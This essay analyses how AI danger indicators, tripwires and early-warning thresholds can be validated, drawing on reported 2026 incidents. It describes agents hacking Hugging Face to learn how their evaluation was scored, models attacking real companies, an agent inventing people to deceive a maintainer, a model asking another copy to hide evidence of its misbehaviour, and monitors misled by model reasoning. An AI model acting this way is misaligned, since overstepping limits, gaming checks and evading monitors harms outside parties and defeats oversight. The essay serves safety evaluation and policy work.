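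If harm builds up slowly, people can change course after the first cases and have less reason to act early on a weak measure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of future. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, particularly for work where mistakes are serious, and that a system must be shown to work at each stage.

By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could cite real incidents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the hundreds of OpenAI agents that reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was scored. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small.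 If future dangerous behaviour also comes to light before agents can cause serious harm or hide their traces well, there will be time to respond.

This is evidence for gradual harm, but it comes from agents that people caught. An agent that hid its traces well would be missing from the sample. The attack also happened during testing, before any customer adoption, so slow adoption offered no protection. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that attackers don't have to wait for organisations' slow adoption either.

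Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain how a dangerous ability could appear without warning. Developers' safety plans often assume that a milder "precursor" ability will appear first. But a model could gain both abilities between two scheduled evaluations, or a single advance could produce both at once. Better elicitation can also raise an existing model's scores abruptly. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of common software flaws. With a new arrangement of tools, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. This result comes from one benchmark and an old model, and it doesn't show that harm would rise as suddenly as the score did.

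Slow harm can also go uncorrected. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an institute researcher describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight, in which systems appear normal most of the time and people often dismiss misbehaviour as glitches. Even when people notice a harm, they have to work out what caused it before they can fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport, where accidents are fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual harm from AI could follow either pattern.

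How much warning people need depends on how quickly they can respond. In the Transformer essay's hypothetical, a new law might take 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire. If the length of tasks agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported in November 2026, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time. At the slower long-run rate of doubling every six to seven months, it would grow 11- to 16-fold. Task length does not measure danger, but lawmakers would be writing rules for a model that was long out of date. A developer that can cut off its own agents' internet access within an hour needs far less notice. Premise 3 therefore gives legislators a stronger reason to prepare early than it gives a company with good control over its systems.

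### The cost of precaution

Some precautions have serious drawbacks and could even increase the risk they are meant to reduce. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build it or banning the publication of model weights, the numbers others need to run a trained model. These policies would leave fewer firms in the market. If many products then relied on the same model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside those few firms would have the deep access that safety work needs. Restrictions might also keep AI from defenders who would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

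Governments have misjudged the downsides of such restrictions before. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and policy changes eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials could hardly have counted those benefits when they first weighed the restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting AI would gain much time, because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

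These are strong objections to particular policies, but premise 4 requires only that some steps impose little burden. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that manufacturers must print nutrition facts concerns process. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process regulation goals, including registering models with the government, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. If a registration rule covers the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues add that leading developers have already promised to take the more burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. Small firms that made no such promises would still face a new burden, although a rule that applied only above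 a certain training cost would exempt most of them.

A step that imposes little burden also has to be effective. Registering a model does not stop it from breaking out of a test, and most process rules reduce harm only indirectly, by producing information. The controls developers put on their own agents fit premise 4 better. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Restricting an agent's internet access during a test may slow the developer's work, but it doesn't shut rivals out of the market or take a useful product away from the public. Banning open models could do both, so a government would need some estimate of the danger averted to justify a ban.

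Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can provide a reliable probability of AI catastrophe. There are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies, including early-warning systems, that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Karnofsky accepts that analysis of these threats will never be as rigorous as it should be and that judgement will play a large part. The lack of good probabilities is a problem for every side, since dismissing a risk as too unlikely to plan for also relies on an estimate.

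### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Much of this debate grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies write and follow safety commitments for their models. Casper and colleagues quote an open letter from several members of Congress, who objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The Transformer essay notes that he also said "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

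That September, 17 researchers set out the academic case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", because they feared that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also wanted early-warning mechanisms "as soon as possible", combining laboratory tests with monitoring of real use, so they were not simply recommending that policymakers wait. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses. The Transformer essay noted that this closely resembles Karnofsky's tripwires.

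Casper and colleagues think a high standard of evidence will lead policymakers to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Some effects are harder to measure than others, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. Many researchers have also received money from the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and worry that AI companies could do the same.

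Casper and colleagues also argue that the 2024 proposal's four milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. The first is a taxonomy of AI risks, and a large public one already existed. They also found that five of the proposal's 17 signatories had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Its publishers later acknowledged in a note that some affiliations were unlisted, but did not name them. Readers were entitled to know about these interests, which are a good reason to check the reasoning carefully but do not show that it is wrong. The history of tobacco also does not show that everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating these people as a single group.

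The two groups are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. Both groups want more transparency and better incident reporting. They disagree more clearly about rules that apply only to models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues found no solid evidence for the thresholds chosen in US and EU policy and asked for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues would use thresholds straight away to decide who has to register or report, because a mistake there would do little harm, but would demand a careful cost-benefit analysis before using them to forbid anything.

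The *California Report* of 2025, whose two lead writers included Rishi Bommasani, moved even closer to Casper and colleagues' position. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm, and they draw lessons from the tobacco and oil industries. They recommend policies that would produce more evidence, such as access for outside researchers, and call thresholds imperfect but necessary. To show that evidence need not mean observed harm, they point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive damage. The comparison is fair but limited, because that prediction rests on well-tested physics and no comparable theory connects an agent's time horizon with its chance of escaping human control.

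### An indicator that means nothing

None of the argument's five steps concerns the quality of the measure. Suppose a developer judges how dangerous a model is by the length of its name, and halts the release of any model whose name has 12 or more characters. Nobody has validated name length as a predictor of catastrophe, and fully validating it would require a catastrophe. The catastrophe might be irreversible and happen too fast for anyone to respond, while delaying one release would do far less harm. The same argument therefore implies that it can be right to halt the release.

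The same argument would support a rule against releasing models with short names, and another against releasing models with long names. A developer that adopted both rules would halt every release, regardless of name length. The premises describe a danger and a protection with acceptable drawbacks, so at most they support protecting against every model. To treat one model differently because of its score, the developer needs a reason to think that high scores are more common among dangerous models than among safe ones.

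Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous. If long names are equally common among dangerous and safe models, a model with a long name still has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a high score on some other test is three times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones, a high score raises the chance to about 3%, which is far from proof but is a reason to examine the model more closely. A developer can't tell from the case against waiting which kind of test it has.

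Frightening anecdotes can mislead people about how dangerous an AI system is. Bing Chat's threats were alarming, and nobody could have proved that they predicted nothing worse, but the chatbot had no means of directly harming anyone. If an indicator only had to be alarming and unvalidated to justify an emergency response, every such conversation would justify one.

### Minimum standards for an unproven indicator

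Developers can screen out useless indicators without waiting for harm. They can reasonably require a plausible causal mechanism that connects the score to the danger. Karnofsky similarly asks that a tripwire correspond to a believable account of how a widely used model with that capability, and without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces. Name length fails this test, but the time horizon passes because an agent trying to copy itself to outside computers would have to complete a long series of steps and recover from surprises. The account should be specific enough for others to criticize, for instance by pointing to a step where skill with software would not help.

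A second candidate is reliability. The same model should get a similar score when evaluators test it again, or when another competent team uses different tasks of the same kind. The length of a model's name passes this test perfectly, so reliability is worth little by itself. The time horizon is less reliable at the top of its range. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that a developer with a tripwire at 10 hours would have been unsure whether the model had crossed it. The measure still easily distinguishes a horizon of a few minutes from one of several hours, and a tripwire that needs only that distinction could reasonably use it.

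The indicator should also put known systems in a sensible order, with those that everyone considers harmless below the threshold. Name length fails this check. "GPT-5.4-mini" has 12 characters and "GPT-6 Astra" has 11, so the imaginary developer would halt the small model and release the far more capable one. But the check is easier to pass than it looks, because researchers can rank existing models by capability but have no agreed ranking by danger, and almost anything that increases as AI improves will give roughly the right order. A model's release date would pass, and it would also be the same every time anyone looked it up. It fails only because no mechanism links it to danger, since a weak model does not become dangerous by coming out later than a strong one.

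An indicator can meet all three standards and still be a poor guide. Using more computing power in training generally makes a model more capable, developers can measure that computing power consistently, and it ranks past models fairly well. But as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note, the amount needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen, so a threshold fixed in one year will miss equally capable models a few years later. Autonomy measures can also meet the three standards without showing whether a model has any tendency to cause harm.

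Even a measure that passes supports adding safeguards much better than it supports removing them. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model proves it has an ability by passing a test, whereas a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. Karnofsky reasons similarly about what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run in practice. A model that passed them might still be unable to do the same thing in the real world, but no practical test could show this, so developers should arguably assume that the model might be dangerous and act accordingly. The argument against waiting does not equally justify relaxing safeguards when a score is low.

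## What outcomes short of catastrophe can and cannot validate

The case against waiting begins with the claim that a measure of danger can't be fully validated until the dangerous outcome occurs. Before then, researchers can still check a score against each behaviour that a catastrophe caused by an autonomous agent would depend on, because these behaviours can also occur on a small scale. The agent would have to do long pieces of work unaided, take unauthorised steps and get past the people and systems meant to stop it. It is much harder to check whether small events predict large ones.

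### Four kinds of outcome

Most of the available evidence comes from ordinary work. If agents with long time horizons finish week-long jobs at real companies and agents with short ones don't, the score measures something that exists outside the test. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, results on a sample of tasks support statistical predictions only about other tasks from the same set. A record of finished software projects is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could acquire money or hide from its developer, and it doesn't show whether the agent would try to do either.

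Unauthorised actions are small breaches of instructions, such as cheating on a test or using someone else's password. They are evidence of how a model tends to behave, and they happen often enough to measure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If an autonomy score predicted which models cheated most, it would have some predictive validity, though only for a minor harm.

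In a contained incident, an agent attacks a real system or deceives a real person, and the damage stays limited. This requires ability, tendency and opportunity at once, so these cases come closer to the danger itself. They are also rare and hard to interpret. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of AI, argues that such warnings are unlikely to be clear.

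Serious harm short of catastrophe, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week, would be stronger evidence still. For cybercrime, some of the necessary data exist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers could in principle check whether losses rise with models' scores, but even a catastrophe as California law defines it, $1 billion of damage, would be only 0.2% of the yearly estimate and would not show up in the total. Finding AI's share requires records of individual incidents. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

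### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed contained incidents, all of which began in tests of hacking ability. The largest was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model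 and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking turned off.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records the first search had missed. In all four, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it identified the system as real. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

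AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

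### Whether the scores predicted them

Most of the models involved had no published time horizon before their incidents. METR publishes horizons only for public models, so the internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had none. After its May 2026 update, METR's list had no figure for Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. METR had added Opus 4.6 in February, a month after that model's incident.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score was close to unusable. On 26 June, about two weeks before the attack, METR (2026) put Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The cheating that made the score unreliable was a better warning than the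 score, because METR had detected more of it in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the cheating and shared reports of incidents inside the company, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But according to Wijk and colleagues, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's internal systems on the day METR published. OpenAI began its security investigation only after the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July.

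METR made a broader judgement that did better. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and expected them to become substantially more robust within months. The July attack fits this forecast fairly well, although OpenAI had launched the agents itself and the forecast gave no probability or date. But METR had also considered the agents' motives and the companies' safeguards, so the match does little to validate any single score.

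AISI also had a near miss to learn from. On 21 July, a week before it discovered its own incident, AISI described a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's test systems by running code on an outside service, and it set off a security alert. AISI's more serious incident also involved internet access and a persistent model. AISI later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider giving agents open internet access.

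Tests of tendency had not predicted the incidents either. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions and tested eight models on them:

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
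|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. By contrast, AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. An ability score that rises with each generation could not have predicted both changes. Anthropic warns that its automated tester deliberately provokes bad behaviour and that the exact order of the models depends on how the tester works, but the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors in the hacking exercise is large.

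### Faulty tests or faulty behaviour

Some security specialists think the incidents show more about careless testing than about the models. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats the Hugging Face attack mainly as a containment failure and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that analysts doubt the models were escaping on their own, because the attacks would not have happened without prompting. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

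But the set-up does not easily explain why models behaved so differently in the same exercise. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Some prompts misled the agent into believing that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. A containment failure does not explain this case either, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

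In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. Researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points within its attack and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task.

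The faulty set-ups gave the models an opportunity to misbehave and often put them under pressure to do so. The incidents therefore help show what these models do when they face a very hard task and can reach outside systems, but they are poor evidence of how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use.

### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is a milder or earlier event that researchers use in place of the harm of interest when they check a measure. Doctors use surrogates because waiting to count deaths is slow. One of the best-known failures of a surrogate involved heart drugs.

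People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats and expected fewer deaths to follow. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by taking patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug and randomly assigning them to that drug or a placebo. Results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, appeared in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

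Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with drugs did not prevent it, and the drugs could cause more dangerous rhythms. So a surrogate may predict harm well and still mislead people who try to reduce the harm by changing the surrogate.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by training a model until its small breaches stopped. Serious breaches should become rarer too if the training removed the model's willingness to break rules. But if it taught the model to break rules only when nobody was watching, fewer small breaches would be recorded while the danger grew. METR raised this worry about Sol's successors, saying it could become more concerned if they showed far fewer visible problems. OpenAI had already reported incidents to METR in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

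Some surrogates predict poorly even before anyone tries to change them. Anthropic measured how often models in training recognised a rule and then argued their way around it. Late in training, Mythos 5 did this in 2.0% of episodes, the lowest rate of the five models compared, and Mythos 5.1 in 2.5%. Ranking the models by this mild behaviour would have placed Mythos 5 as the safest. The comparison is rough because the models trained on different mixes of tasks.

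Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task, looks like a better surrogate. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and the seven other models in the table never did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because researchers increased the milder behaviour and the more serious one increased with it, although the attack was only simulated.

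### What a clean record can show

Most test runs end without an incident, and it is easy to read too much into that. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 300 times and sees no unauthorised action. If each run independently has a probability p of producing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

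(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore be zero or as high as about 1%. At 1%, another 10,000 runs would produce about 100 events, and a popular agent might complete that many jobs in a day. (A quick way to estimate the upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.)

Smaller samples rule out much less. In AISI's exercise, the five models other than Mythos 5 and Sol had 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each, and took no unauthorised actions. Nine runs without an unauthorised action are compatible with a rate as high as 28%, so any of the five could be as prone to such actions as Mythos 5, which took them in 21% of its runs.

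The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. One agent in AISI's exercise left instructions that later agents found and used. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents joined after one found a way in, so they don't count as hundreds of independent events.

A rate that is low on average can also be high under particular conditions. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. Yet Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs when Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incident. If those conditions were common in a new setting, severely harmful actions could be common there too, despite the low average.

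Finally, a clean record depends on how well people have searched. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. When the company tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and this misled the monitor. The monitor flagged about half when the company removed the model's reasoning. If a monitor misses half of all events, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and another 10,000 runs could produce 200 events.

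### Safeguards that hide the evidence

Even a complete count is hard to interpret once people act on a score. Suppose a developer's test raises an alarm about ten models, the developer strengthens the safeguards on all of them, and a year passes without an incident. Perhaps the stronger safeguards stopped six of the models from causing one, or perhaps none of the ten would have. In both cases the developer's records contain ten alarms and no incidents, so the developer can't use them to tell true alarms from false ones. The censoring problem is that responding to an alarm removes the outcome that would have shown whether the alarm was right.

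Incident records can even make an accurate measure look inaccurate. If a developer gives high-scoring models extra safeguards that prevent incidents, and one of ten low-scoring models with ordinary safeguards causes an incident, the low-scoring models will have the worse record. A pause in training, which some developers chose in 2026, can similarly hide evidence of whether the measure is accurate.

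The 2026 incidents largely avoided this problem because the testers had turned off the usual filters. Anthropic later checked its first three cases against its public safeguards and found that its filters against hacking would have blocked all three. A separate system for stopping dangerous actions by coding agents would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. With the hacking filters on, the Mythos 5 case would probably have appeared in the records only as a blocked session. It would hardly have stood out, because those filters block so much legitimate activity in hacking tests that Anthropic doesn't use them there. The lack of safeguards made the incidents less typical of ordinary use, but it let investigators see how the models behaved when nothing stopped them.

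### Ways to validate in part

Registering predictions before a model's release makes it harder to explain away a wrong forecast. Before METR had published a figure, Donahue (2026) used other benchmark results to predict a time horizon of about 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). That result is consistent with Donahue's prediction, but it would also have been consistent with a prediction of 30 hours. Donahue also predicted one score from others, which is easier than predicting behaviour.

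A registered prediction about behaviour would need to specify the model, its permissions and safeguards, the number of runs and the expected rate. For example, an evaluator might predict from two models' autonomy scores that model A will attempt unauthorised actions in 2% to 5% of 5,000 runs, and at least twice as often as model B. If A's rate were 0.1%, or B's rate were higher than A's, the evaluator would have to trust the score less as a predictor of unauthorised actions.

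Checking such predictions requires good incident reports. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Readers also need to know how many runs took place without an incident. AISI and Anthropic disclosed how many runs they had reviewed, but OpenAI withheld some figures from the METR investigation's published report, which gives the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands". *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also notes that some matters remain undisclosed.

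Outside investigators also face limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They were also not asked to assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Apollo Research has proposed that a government agency collect data on how well evaluations prevent harm. Pooled records could reveal patterns too rare for any one company to find.

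To reduce the censoring problem, developers can count attempts as well as harm. A filter that blocks a break-in can still record the attempt. On an isolated network, where mistakes would do no damage, evaluators could also randomly assign half of each model's runs to a filter that blocks risky actions and half to one that only records them. If high-scoring models attempted more unauthorised actions in the record-only runs, the score would have passed a fair test. The difference between the two halves would show how much the blocking prevented.

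Rerunning an incident with one detail changed allows a similar comparison. When Anthropic added clues that Opus 4.7's attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In the original incident, the internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

These experiments are informative only if models behave in simulations as they would outside them. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model took severely harmful actions only in runs where it correctly believed that something about the situation was fake. More capable models may become better at telling simulations from the real world, so the experiments could be least reliable for the models that worry evaluators most.

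## How tripwires and early-warning thresholds are built

A developer that can only partly validate a score still has to decide what to do when the score rises. Several developers have decided this in advance through what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a model has a certain capability, the developer delays the model's release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

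The trigger can be the dangerous capability itself or an earlier sign of it, and the developer can use one test or several to detect it. These choices affect how much warning the developer gets and what is most likely to go wrong.

### Tripwires at the dangerous level

The simplest design puts the tripwire at the dangerous capability. Karnofsky's example is a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, its developer must make sure ordinary users can't easily get such help from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly sets a capability threshold for each risk the company tracks, and commits the company not to deploy a model that has crossed one until it has built sufficient safeguards.

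The company that built a model usually decides whether it has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Other companies are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that it was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision. Many thresholds also relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so two people could agree on a test result but disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

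A tripwire set at the level where a capability becomes dangerous gives a late warning, because the capability already exists when anyone detects it and the safeguards may take months to build. Karnofsky would reserve if-then commitments for safeguards that are expensive or need long preparation, such as protecting a model's weights from determined thieves. A developer can adopt quick, cheap protections without a tripwire, as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible. Tripwires would therefore apply mainly to safeguards that a developer can't put in place quickly after a model crosses one.

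### Early-warning thresholds

An early-warning threshold is set below the dangerous level. Crossing it usually leads to more testing and preparation, with the full safeguards following only if the model gets closer to danger.

Anthropic turned a tripwire into an early-warning threshold in October 2024. Its original policy had treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the change log in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, the company tests it further and speeds up its preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, required the stronger safeguards.

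A model can cross an early-warning threshold without being dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The main weakness is that a model may pass through the whole safety margin between two rounds of testing. To prevent this, Anthropic included a sixfold buffer in its first policy, which was meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before further scaling took a model to the threshold. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict the buffer's size with its methods.

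People can also ignore the warning. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes how a developer facing a tight deadline might dismiss a first warning as a false alarm and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. Ignoring a warning is easier when the threshold commits the developer only to prepare, because outsiders cannot readily see whether it has prepared.

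### Screening tests and limit tests

Convincing tests of a dangerous capability are slow and expensive, so developers mostly run easier ones. Karnofsky proposes a way to connect the two. For each tripwire, a developer first describes a limit test (Karnofsky's "limit eval"), the hardest test anyone could run within about a year. It might require the model to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. The developer then designs cheaper tests of skills a model would need to pass the limit test. If the model fails one of these, the developer has evidence that it would also fail the limit test and can stop testing. If the model passes them all, the developer needs harder tests, and eventually the limit test itself.

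A hypothetical limit test for self-replication might put an agent in a sealed imitation of the internet and ask it to earn money, rent computers and keep a copy of itself running for a month. The screening test might ask it only to get a model running on one rented machine. An agent that can't do this seems unlikely to pass the limit test.

That conclusion depends on the screening task being a true prerequisite. If the agent could pay a person to set up the machine, failing to set it up itself would prove little. Weak elicitation could also cause a capable model to fail the screening task, and then nobody would run the limit test on it. A model that passes the limit test triggers the safeguards. Karnofsky leaves open who should enforce this.

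### Graded precursor capabilities

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a series of smaller triggers. A precursory capability is a skill that a model needs in order to carry out some more dangerous action. Apollo Research arranges these skills in zones, from basic abilities to the edge of unacceptable risk. Its example is scheming, in which a model deceives people while pursuing a goal of its own. A company could attach a different safety commitment to each zone.

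Government institutes would have a larger role in this design than in the others. A developer would tell a body such as the UK AI Security Institute about a precursor as soon as it found one, before releasing the model. The institute would guard the information more closely the nearer the precursor was to unacceptable risk, and would alert institutes in other countries that could keep the information secure. Apollo Research also wants standards bodies to agree on a common list of precursors, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, first seek agreement among developers. Developers know the models well, but they would be writing the first draft of triggers that bind them.

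Graded triggers work poorly if capabilities arrive in an unexpected order, or if a model gains a precursor and the dangerous ability at once, as Barnett and Thiergart warned. Requiring a precursor to be indispensable also raises the same problem as the screening test, because a model that finds another route can become dangerous without the precursor.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Any of these triggers can place the burden of proof on either side. A rule-out design requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, while a rule-in design requires them only after someone shows that the model has it.

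Suppose an agent completes half of the steps needed for self-replication, and the testers disagree about whether it could complete the rest with better tools. Given the same evidence, a developer with a rule-out design would apply the safeguards and one with a rule-in design would not, even if they agreed about how likely the danger is.

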